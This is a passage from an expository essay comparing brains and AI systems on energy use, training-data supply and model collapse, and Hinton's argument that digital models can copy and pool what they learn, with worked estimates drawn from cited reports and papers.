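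The comparison is also fair only if the letters are equally good. A model that succeeds once in four attempts uses four times the energy per success, and someone has to spend time spotting the failures. These failures matter little for a letter but a lot for an agent's task that already takes hundreds of watt-hours.

Producing a joule of food and a joule of electricity also takes different amounts of sunlight. If farming turns about 0.35% of the sunlight on a field into food energy, a 20-watt brain needs 5.7 kilowatts of sunlight. If solar panels and the grid deliver about 13% as electricity, a 1,000-watt chip needs 7.7 kilowatts. The brain's fiftyfold advantage in power almost disappears, although this leaves out the energy used to make tractors, panels and chips. The comparison also applies only to solar power, and the IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for data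 centres in the United States by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

These figures date quickly. The IEA estimates that the energy for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Oviedo and colleagues expect improvements in models, software and chips to cut it by another factor of 8 to 20. Brains do not improve nearly that quickly, although a person can learn to do a task faster.

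### Energy per education

Altman accepted the question about AI's electricity use as fair, unlike the claims about ChatGPT's water use, and then pointed out that training a human takes energy too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman also wanted a fast move to nuclear, wind or solar power.

Over a person's first 20 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, and a 100-watt body uses about 17.5. Yanagida and colleagues cite a figure on the order of a gigawatt-hour for training GPT-3, and estimates of several tens of times as much for newer models.

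The largest runs may now take more than that. Training GPT-3 in 2020 required about 10^23 FLOP, and Genewein and colleagues report that the compute in the largest runs grew about fourfold a year. After six years of such growth, the largest run would require 4 × 10^26 FLOP. At 2.5 × 10^11 operations per joule, it would use about 450 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Newer chips may well have cut that figure by half or more. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, and until they do, outsiders must rely on estimates like this one.

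| Training run | Energy | Equivalent in 20-year brains | Equivalent in 20-year bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi and Hayashi's model with 1 billion weights | 2 megawatt-hours | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | about 1 gigawatt-hour | 290 | 57 |
| A newer model at 30 times GPT-3 | 30 gigawatt-hours | 8,600 | 1,700 |
| The largest run of 2026, by extrapolation | 450 gigawatt-hours | 130,000 | 26,000 |

Training energy rises so steeply partly because each extra joule improves the model less than the one before. If a model's prediction error is proportional to C^-α, where C is the compute, then the improvement from one more joule is proportional to C^-(α+1). With α at 0.05, the last joule of a run ten times as large yields about one-eleventh as much improvement. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute these diminishing returns to the way models learn and to losses in the equipment, because present machines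 are much too far from the Landauer limit for it to have any effect.

Developers train a model once for all its users, whereas each child needs its own upbringing. If a model answers a billion queries a day for a year before its successor replaces it, a 30-gigawatt-hour training run adds 0.08 watt-hours to each query, and a 450-gigawatt-hour run adds 1.2. The larger addition is about four times the energy used to answer a typical query, so leaving out training, as Altman's preferred comparison does, can omit most of the energy. Experiments and failed attempts would add more.

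Leaving out education understates human energy use just as much. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years works 72,000 hours in total. Spread over those hours, the food eaten in the first 20 years of life adds 243 watt-hours to each one, on top of the 100 that the body uses during the hour itself. Half an hour of letter-writing therefore takes about 170 watt-hours, plus the laptop's energy use. The model's draft takes 1.5 watt-hours, even with the larger training run included. AI still uses less energy for short pieces of writing, provided that a great many people use the same model.

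Training adds much more energy to each query when a model has few users. If the model that took 450 gigawatt-hours to train answered only a million queries in total, each query's share of that energy would be 450 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in two and a half years.

Counting the food a child eats as training energy is also odd. Parents don't raise children to write letters, and a child would eat the same amount over 20 years if AI wrote every letter. A training run, by contrast, is done only to produce a model, and its electricity is an extra demand on the grid. Altman's comparison rebuts the idea that intelligence took no energy before computers, but it doesn't address the questioner's concern about how much electricity AI will need.

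Altman's widest comparison included the 100 billion people who have ever lived. If each lived for 30 years on 100 watts, together they used about 2.6 million terawatt-hours, enough to run the data centres of 2025 for more than 5,000 years. But models learn from what those people wrote, so the comparison should count this energy for both humans and AI.

### All brains and all data centres

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, or 55 gigawatts on average. The brains of 8.2 billion people, at 20 watts each, use 164 gigawatts. Data centres therefore use about a third as much power as all human brains, and about a fifteenth as much as all human bodies. Much of that electricity goes to ordinary computing, such as email and shopping, so AI's share is smaller.

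The IEA's figures also show that efficiency gains have done little to hold down total electricity use. Data centres designed for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025, even though the energy needed for a given task was falling at least tenfold a year. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, those data centres could have done about 15 times as many as the year before, but part of the gain went into tasks that need more energy. The IEA also notes that the main developers reported three times as many active users.

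Earlier in 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its annual World Energy Outlook, published in November, raised this slightly to about 1,000. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), the newer figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies governments have announced. It equals an average of 114 gigawatts, about 70% of the power used by all the human brains alive today. Kitson adds that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 70%, less than their electricity use, so each kilowatt-hour would produce somewhat less carbon dioxide.

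The IEA's projection is uncertain and may be low. It would add 53 to 59 gigawatts of average demand over five years, while SemiAnalysis expects more than 50 gigawatts of data centres to open in 2027 alone. Part of the gap arises because new data centres use less power than their capacity. Operators fill them gradually, and at first often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so either many projects will open late or data centres will need more power than the IEA expects.

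### Whether power limits AI now

Supplying three per cent of the world's electricity is possible, but delivering it to particular places soon is difficult. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, mentions 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and regards power grids, rather than chips, as the bottleneck. According to the same outlook, 50 gigawatts is roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak.

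AI data centres are also hard for a grid to supply. The IEA expects one rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, to match the peak demand of 65 households by 2027. The servers' load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, so operators need batteries to smooth it.

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection have started to build their own gas-fired plants, mostly in the United States. They have to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs to supply its fluctuating load reliably. Gas turbines are scarce after orders rose by 70% in 2025. Only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply perhaps 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data-centre operators have also signed conditional agreements for 45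 gigawatts from small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024. These reactors have not been built yet, so they will not relieve the grid soon.

Neighbours can stop a project as well. The IEA reports that communities are opposing data centres, mainly over electricity prices and the environment, and authorities may go as far as freezing permits, as in Texas. The agency doesn't think higher prices are inevitable. A grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, which can lower prices. But one large data centre may require new power lines and plants, and if demand is lower than planned, other customers may have to pay for them.

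A rough price comparison supports the view that timely grid connections are scarcer than affordable energy. A 1,000-watt chip that runs for four years uses 35 megawatt-hours, which costs about $3,500 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The chip costs around $35,000. An owner whose chip is waiting for a connection would gladly pay twice the usual rate for electricity, and the builders of oversized gas plants are doing something similar.

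Power therefore limits how fast AI can expand, but it isn't the only limit. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. It also considers the growth of data centres sensitive to investors' mood, because companies can no longer fund it all themselves. In July, Altman ranked transistors ahead of electricity as a limit. More power would immediately allow more AI only where the chips have arrived but the building has no electricity connection.

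If power limits hold AI data centres to the growth in electricity use that the IEA projects, effective compute would grow considerably more slowly than the forecast tenfold a year, but growth would come nowhere near stopping. The IEA projects that these data centres will triple their electricity use by 2030, an increase of about 25% a year. Suppose that chips' calculation per joule improves 1.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for calculation per dollar. Computing capacity would then grow about 1.9-fold a year, instead of the 3.75-fold that Genewein and colleagues' trends for chips and spending imply. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 5.6-fold a year. After five years it would be about 5,500 times today's level, rather than 100,000 times.

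*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) predicts that a different energy limit, the amount of waste heat the Earth can shed, will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. This limit is real but distant. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, more than two million times the power used by all data centres. If data centres doubled their power use every five years, they would take more than 70 years to reach 1% of the sunlight absorbed.

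Zhu and Zhu also argue that comparing one chip with one brain leaves out the waste in human organisations. If everyone in a group has to keep in touch with everyone else, the number of links grows with the square of the group's size. Better planning by AI could save more energy than the chips use. For example, by their figures, computing the best routes for cargo ships takes tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours, while bad routes burn tens of thousands of tonnes of extra fuel. Ten thousand tonnes of fuel oil hold about 110 million kilowatt-hours, so the saving would be thousands of times the energy used for computing. But AI can save this much only where that much is being wasted and the captains follow its advice. Zhu and Zhu also expect people to use much of the saved energy to produce more.

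### Energy as a shared limit

Brains and machines both need energy. They differ greatly in how efficiently they use it, but only in degree, and which is more efficient depends on the task.

An AI system's energy limit can still be relaxed in ways that a single brain's cannot. The system's owner can use a thousand times the usual energy on one hard query, and engineers can reduce the energy that next year's queries will need. But a company can also put a thousand people on a problem, so the difference between an AI system and an organisation is again one of degree.

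Whether energy is a limit depends on what someone is trying to do. Cheaper electricity would not noticeably improve the answer to a typical query. Builders of new data centres do run into the limit, because they can order chips faster than a utility can build power lines.

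## How much data AI systems learn from and whether it runs out

AI models need data to learn from, as well as power and chips. People need data too, and one person can take in only so much language. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear 144,000 words a day and about 4.2 billion in 80 years.

Recent models learn from thousands of times as much. The figures for four of the models below come from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The figure for DeepSeek-V4 comes from Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services.

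| Model | Training tokens | Words, at 0.75 per token | Lifetimes of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 6 trillion | 1,500 |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 9 trillion | 2,200 |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 13 trillion | 3,000 |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 18 trillion | 4,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | at least 32 trillion | 24 trillion | 5,700 |

The conversion is rough because more than a third of Beam's tokens are computer code and some of Motif 3's tokens contain several words. Motif 3's figure should therefore be somewhat higher.

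Children learn to speak well from much less than a lifetime of listening. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank puts a soft upper bound of about a million words a month on the speech a child hears, or 60 million words by the age of five. A child in a home with little talk may hear a tenth of that. DeepSeek-V4's training set is 400,000 times as large as the higher figure and 4 million times as large as the lower one.

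Frank's 2023 comparison used older models, such as GPT-3 with its 500 billion tokens, and found that they trained on three to five orders of magnitude (1,000 to 100,000 times) more language than children hear. *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025) put the gap at sometimes as much as six orders of magnitude, or a million-fold. The gap widened because the training datasets grew.

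### An advantage or a weakness

A model can take in 5,700 lifetimes of text, which no organism could, and learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages from it. Someone who thinks machines escape biological limits can count this as an advantage. A sceptic can use the same figure to argue that models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need a great deal of data to reach a given level of skill.

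Both can be right, because a model that can learn from a lot of data has an advantage where data is plentiful, even if needing that much holds it back where data is scarce. To find out how much data a model needs, researchers have to train one on the amount a child gets and test what it has learned.

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition whose entrants may train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. A child at Frank's upper bound would hear 100 million words in about eight years. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries trained on 100 million words could pick the grammatical sentence out of a pair about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They still scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

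The small models also lacked in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt without changing the weights. The organisers had hoped to test the entries this way but found that it did not work with so little data. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is about 30 times what a five-year-old has heard. Frank points out that a child who hears very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game.

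The 2026 results for the ten-million-word track look similar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries from September. On questions about everyday physical actions, the entries scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would give 37.5. They scored only 17 to 29 on keeping track of objects as they move, but 67 to 73 on grammar. The top entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carries out research on its own, and scored 0.45 points higher overall than the best rival.

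Yang and colleagues suggest one reason for the weak results on moving objects. Suppose someone in a text moves a key from a drawer to a box, and the model must later predict where the key is. A model trained on text where "key" often appears near "drawer" can predict most sentences about keys without learning to track the move. Their system hid more of the nearby clues during training so that the model had to use earlier text.

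How much data a model needs depends heavily on the skill. A model can learn grammar from little more than the amount of language a child gets, but it needs far more to understand what it has read and use it flexibly. Frank adds that researchers often test models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with plenty of help, so the tests may account for part of the gap.

### What children see and feel

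Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, argues that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. In his calculation, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. If each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, the child's brain has received 1.15 × 10^15 bytes from the eyes alone. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4's training text comes to 1.3 × 10^14 bytes, about a ninth as much.

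LeCun later lowered the rate to one byte a second per fibre, which makes the two totals nearly equal. The lower rate fits a 2006 estimate by Kristin Koch and colleagues, who recorded from guinea-pig retinas and calculated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At either of LeCun's rates, the child seems to learn from a large amount of data.

But bytes from the eye and bytes of text are hard to compare, because most of what the eye sends in one second repeats the second before, while text has far less repetition. Children born blind also learn to talk, so a child can't need all that visual data to learn a language. Blind children still touch things, hear the world and talk with people who respond to them. Frank lists this social exchange as another possible reason children learn so fast, since adults simplify their speech and fit it to what the child is doing.

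Attempts to give models some of these benefits have achieved little so far. BabyLM has a track for models that learn from pictures as well as words. In 2025 it drew one entry, which scored below the organisers' own models. Those models scored lower on language than the best text-only models. The track's design may partly explain these results, because entrants had to use image features that another network had already extracted. A new track let models learn from a teacher model's feedback, but ordinary training on text still worked better.

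Machines can also learn from video. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that the web's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, more than twice its indexed text. But video doesn't show what would have happened if the viewer had acted differently, and robots need that kind of data.

### What evolution passes on

Children may inherit some knowledge through evolution, and a fair count of the data they learn from should include it. Frank mentions the theory that infants start with some knowledge of objects, agents and events.

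Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate how much computation life on Earth has performed. Photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts of sunlight, and dividing that by the energy of a chemical bond gives 10^33 to 10^35 bonds made or broken every second. Over four billion years, this adds up to 10^50 to 10^52 operations. They compare this with the 10^14 to 10^15 bits in a language model's training data and conclude that natural intelligence had a vastly larger training set.

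That conclusion compares operations with bits, and nearly all the operations are ordinary chemistry in plants and microbes. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that brain signalling accounts for at most a few per cent of the operations in a human body. The paper also puts the power use of data centres in the United States at about half a terawatt, nine times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. This mistake undermines the paper's claim that American data centres use ten times as much energy as Americans eat, but it doesn't affect the estimate for evolution.

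The size of the genome is a better guide to how much information a child inherits. A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds 775 megabytes. Only about a tenth of the sequence shows signs that natural selection has preserved it, and that part would fit in 80 megabytes. A model with 100 billion one-byte weights takes up 100 gigabytes, about 130 times the size of the whole genome.

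The genome is also much too small to describe an adult brain. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 16,000 times more information than the genome can hold. Genes can therefore pass on rules for how a brain grows and learns, but not a list of its connections. In this respect, the genome is more like the program that sets up and trains a network than like the trained weights. This also limits Griffiths's comparison of evolution with metalearning, because his outer loop passes on a separate starting value for every weight, and the genome can't do that for every synapse.

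Evolution helps explain why children learn quickly. It gave them a better way to learn, not the equivalent of trillions of words, and the small size of the genome suggests that this method has a short description. Engineers might find a comparable method.

The comparison also depends on what counts as training. If evolution counts as training for a child, a model's training could correspond to both evolution and childhood. An adult learning a new game would then be comparable to a large model learning the game from its prompt, and both can learn it from a page of rules.

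### When the text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues made the best-known forecast of the data wall, the point at which demand for useful human-made data exceeds the supply. They estimated the supply from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, using an average of 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

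Much of this text is of poor quality, and the researchers judged that a developer could use 10 to 40% of it without hurting a model's performance. But developers can train a model on good text several times, which the researchers treated as increasing the supply up to fivefold. After both adjustments, they estimated the effective stock at about 400 trillion tokens.

They estimated demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. One was to extend the past trend, in which the largest datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year. The other started from compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, and the most efficient use of compute needs about 20 tokens per weight. For a training run of C FLOP, the best number of tokens is therefore

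D = √(20C/6)

A training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need as much text as the effective stock contains. Villalobos and colleagues expected training runs to reach this size between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Many developers train smaller models on more text than is most efficient for training, because smaller models use less compute to run. That would use up the stock about a year earlier.

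Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens of text that search engines can't reach. Training on all of it would delay the point when AI systems run out of data by only about a year and a half, and would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it.

### The supply in late 2026

The datasets that developers disclose have grown more slowly than the past trend implied. Tramel, who tracks the data behind published models, lists Llama 3.1 at 15.6 trillion tokens in July 2024. At the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, datasets would have reached about 90 trillion tokens two years later, nearly three times the figure for DeepSeek-V4. The compute formula came closer, giving 37 trillion tokens for the largest run of 2026, which took 4 × 10^26 FLOP by the rough extrapolation used earlier for energy. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, runs will reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in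 about three and a half years, in 2030. Several leading companies keep the size of their datasets secret, so they may be closer to the limit than estimated here.

Good text is already scarcer than text in general. Beam's developers had 13.7 trillion different tokens and trained on 23.8 trillion by repeating some of them. They evidently preferred repeating their best text to using everything they had. They used their code 2.3 times on average and their science and mathematics 2.1 times, but left more than a quarter of their foreign-language web text unused.

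Companies also pay for better material. According to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), AI companies are buying old books in orders of up to a million, and some booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. A million books of 100,000 words each come to about 130 billion tokens, or 0.4% of DeepSeek-V4's training set. The books add so little to the total that buyers must want them for their quality or subject matter.

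Selling expert knowledge has become a business. Snorkel AI used to sell tools for labelling data and now sells finished datasets, according to Yao's article *大模型竞争进入下半场* in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). Investors value the company at more than $3.5 billion, three times as much as a year before. Paying people to write more would achieve little. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

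Less text is available for training AI in most languages than in English. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If that share holds for the 510 trillion tokens of indexed text, about 7 trillion are in Chinese, and filtering would leave 1 to 3 trillion. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Chinese developers can also train on English text, since much of what a model learns in one language carries over to another.

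According to Elon Musk, AI developers have already used up the data that people have produced, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever likewise believes that "peak data" has arrived. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disagrees, pointing out that nearly all these AI models learned from the public web. The disclosed figures support OpenMined on how much data remains, but they don't show that a model would learn much from the remaining text.

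### Reading the same text again

Training a model repeatedly on the same text works for a while. After too many passes, the model starts to overfit, which means it memorises accidental details of the text and gets worse at predicting new text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how far better methods can postpone a shortage of training text. They note that web text grows about 3% a year, while the compute used for training grows fourfold. To simulate a future with plenty of compute but little text, they used only 200 million tokens, about as much language as a twelve-year-old has heard, and set no limit on compute. With the standard method, making more passes over the same text eventually made the model worse, and so did adding more weights.

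Their main remedy was weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero so that the model keeps only what the data strongly supports. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one very large model. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combined result, even with unlimited compute. A single small model trained to imitate eight averaged ones kept 83% of the benefit, so users would not have to run all eight.

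Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training exercise in which the model predicts the next token while random parts of the preceding text are hidden. This helped about as much as 1.3 times more text. The result also helps explain why earlier work found that diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden words, do better than ordinary ones when data is scarce. Xu and colleagues found that most of this advantage disappeared once the ordinary models had enough weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small during training.

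They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. Older formulas treat the effects of data and model size as separate, so they underestimate how much the largest models would lose when text runs out.

If compute grows fourfold a year, the most efficient amount of training text doubles each year, so a 5.17-fold saving in data offsets about 2.4 years of growth. Kim and colleagues' measurements suggest that the saving would persist with more data, though nobody has shown this at trillions of tokens. The saving is small compared with the 400,000-fold gap in data between DeepSeek-V4 and a five-year-old.

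### Learning from text that models write

Models can produce as much text as anyone wants. By early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a year of this output would contain nearly as many words as the high-quality text in Common Crawl, a public archive of part of the web. Llama 3.1's developers used no text from other models in the main part of its training. Two years later, A.X K2's developers used stronger open models to write some of its training text. Training on a stronger model's text lets a weaker model catch up, but the best model has no stronger model to learn from.

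In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text became steadily worse, a decline they named model collapse. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different coloured tails. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original articles in each round.

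Collapse begins with the loss of rare cases. If a fact appears in one of every thousand documents, a sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of missing it. When that happens, the next model can't learn the fact or write about it. Each generation of models loses more rare cases and accumulates more errors.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this experiment throws away the old data in every round, which real developers need not do. They repeated it with language models, image generators and models of molecules, but added each generation's output to everything that came before. The models did not collapse. In a simple case, linear regression with equal amounts of data from each generation, they could also prove why. If the error is e after the first round, then after n rounds it is

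- n × e if new data replaces the old
- at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e if the data accumulates

When data accumulates across rounds, the new data in round n makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise adds at most e/n² to the squared error. That error is therefore at most 1.55e after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65e. Without accumulation, it reaches 10e after ten rounds.

Gerstgrasser's result shows that collapse is not inevitable, since developers can keep their old human-written text. But keeping it only limits the error and does not improve the models, and new human text is getting harder to find. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew finding that AI appears to have helped produce over a third of the pages added to the web after ChatGPT came out. Kili Technology reports that DeepSeek removes automatically generated pages from its web data to prevent collapse.

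### Where calculation can replace collection

Synthetic data helps most when something other than the model can check it. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful methods more likely. The grades add information the model did not have. The model's owner can get more of this data by spending more on compute, if there are enough problems of the right difficulty.

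Games were the earliest clear success for AI systems that generate their own training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, by playing 44 million games against itself. At an hour per game, a person would need about 5,000 years of nonstop play to match that. Needing so many games did not matter, because the rules of chess are enough to decide who won each one. Mathematics works the same way when a proof checker can confirm each step. AlphaGeometry, also from DeepMind, learned to solve olympiad geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. Code suits this approach nearly as well, although a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

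In these fields, the answer follows from rules the computer already has. Calculation alone cannot reveal last month's rainfall in Nairobi or the side effects of an untested drug, and a model that guesses at them produces text without evidence. Simulations can help where the underlying laws are known well enough, but somebody still has to check the results against real-world measurements.

Yao describes a project in which specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center wrote eight rules for sorting patient records, and Snorkel's software applied them. The resulting model was 93% accurate at identifying a type of cancer. The rules replaced much of the hand labelling, but the project still needed real patients' records, including 3,200 that experts had labelled to test the rules.

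Villalobos and colleagues doubted that the success of synthetic data would extend to fields where answers are hard to check. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful and think developers may overcome a data shortage "relatively smoothly" with data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. The proofs and programs of 2026 support this view for fields where answers are easy to check. AI systems acting in the real world, however, can collect data only as fast as events happen.

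### Whether data limits AI now

Organisms and AI systems both have to learn from data, but different things limit how much they can take in. A person is limited by waking hours, and nobody can buy more of those. A developer can buy books, hire specialists or use compute to generate practice problems, and can train one set of weights on thousands of lifetimes of text. An organisation could divide the same reading among 5,700 people, but none of them would have read all of it. The gap in how much one learner can take in is therefore a difference in kind. Children are still well ahead in sample efficiency, but that is a difference in degree.

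More web text of average quality would probably do little for today's best models. More good code or scientific text would help, which is why developers train on what they have more than once. The shortage is most severe for languages with little writing and for facts that no one has recorded. For example, a developer can't get data on how patients respond to a new drug until some patients have taken it. In mathematics and games, developers are more likely to run short of compute or suitable problems.

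## Copying a trained model and pooling what the copies learn

When a developer divides a training set among thousands of copies of a model, every copy ends up with what all of them have learned. No group of human readers can do this. Geoffrey Hinton thinks this ability is digital machines' biggest advantage over brains. It is also the strongest candidate for a difference in kind between AI systems and organisms.

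### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton came to this argument while looking for a way to save power. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) traces the idea to his 2022 paper, which discusses the principle that software should be separable from hardware. Engineers write programs for an instruction set, a list of basic operations that all chips of one type carry out in the same way, so a program does the same thing on any of those chips. The same is true of a trained network's weights. Hinton calls such computation immortal because the weights can still be used on another machine when one fails.

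Learning tunes each connection in a brain to the particular neurons it joins, and no two neurons are quite alike. One person's connection strengths would therefore be useless in anyone else's brain, even if we could copy them. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware".

In 2022 Hinton was interested in mortal hardware as a way to run networks on very little power. He later became more impressed by what would be lost by using it. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he calls large-scale digital computation "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation. In a 2026 interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he had always expected AI to get smarter by becoming more like the brain, but then realised that digital systems already had something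 "much better than our brains".

Hinton describes two abilities of neural networks, which are listed separately on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page about his 2025 talk. A network can survive the destruction of its hardware if somebody has stored its weights. Copies can also pool what they learn, which he estimates makes them millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. An AI system can have the first ability without using the second, since an operator can copy a finished model and never train it again.

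### The arithmetic of pooling

Pooling works in rounds. All n copies start with the same weights, w. Each copy reads different data and computes Δᵢ, the change to the weights that would reduce its own errors. The copies exchange these changes, and each applies the average:

w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

All the copies then have the same weights again, and the next round begins.

Suppose a model has only two weights, which are its estimates of the price of an apple and the price of a pear. An apple costs 3 and a pear costs 5. One copy of the model receives only apple prices and the other only pear prices, and each computes the change that would move its estimate for that fruit halfway to the actual price.

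| | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Change from the copy that sees apples | +1 | 0 |
| Change from the copy that sees pears | 0 | +2 |
| Average change | +0.5 | +1 |
| Both copies after one round | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both copies after ten rounds | 2.89 | 4.77 |

After ten rounds, the copy that saw only apples also has a good estimate for pears. A single machine that read both prices in every round would have reached exactly the same result.

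Large training runs depend on this method. By the extrapolation used earlier for energy, the largest run of 2026 took about 4 × 10^26 operations. One B200 chip running at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 5,600 years to do that many, while 100,000 of them would need three weeks. In such a run, each group of chips holds one copy of the model, and the groups pool their changes after every step. Developers could not have built today's largest models without pooling, so Hinton's claim is well supported for training.

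### A trillion bits and ten bits a second

According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits, or one bit per weight. People share information much more slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second. At that rate, conveying a trillion bits would take almost 3,200 years.

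The estimate measures how much uncertainty a person's actions resolve each second. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder, or blinking between keystrokes, adds nothing to the total because the text stays the same.

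People also take in information slowly, so slow fingers don't explain the low rate. Zheng and Meister describe a competitor who inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. Specifying one of the cube's possible positions takes 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits a second during the inspection. A record-holder who memorised a shuffled pack of cards managed 18 bits a second. Their other figures range from about 5, for choosing between simple responses or memorising random binary digits, to 30–50, for recognising objects. A study of 17 languages found that speech conveys 39 bits a second. Even at that rate, conveying a trillion bits would take about 800 years.

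The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection matters more for how much the brain processes than for how much people can share. A gymnast's brain handles many such signals during a somersault, but she can describe few of them to a pupil.

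Elon Musk hopes to bypass slow speech and typing with an implant that connects the brain directly to a computer, according to Scientific American. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* repeats a half-joking prediction by Zheng and Meister that typing through such an implant may eventually approach the rate of a phone call. If the limit is in the brain, as the cube and card results suggest, a faster connection won't remove it.

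The figure of 3,200 years is still misleading, because it compares two different quantities. Zheng and Meister count only information the receiver couldn't have predicted, whereas Hinton counts everything the copies send. Suppose the copies together read ten million tokens in each round. If the model needs about 3 bits to encode a token of new text, as the larger model in Takahashi and Hayashi's example did, the text contains at most about 30 million bits that are new to the model. Each copy computes its change from this text and the weights that all the copies already share, so the changes can't convey more than 30 million bits of new information, however many bits the copies use to send them. A person would need five weeks to convey that much at 10 bits a second. A cluster can do it in seconds or minutes, so the gap is still enormous, but much smaller than Hinton's trillion bits imply.

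The copies could instead send one another the text they learned from, which would take far fewer bits than a change to every weight, but each copy would then have to process all of it. Averaging the weight changes spares them that work. People can also send each other whole libraries very quickly, but every recipient still has to read the books.

### What exact copying costs

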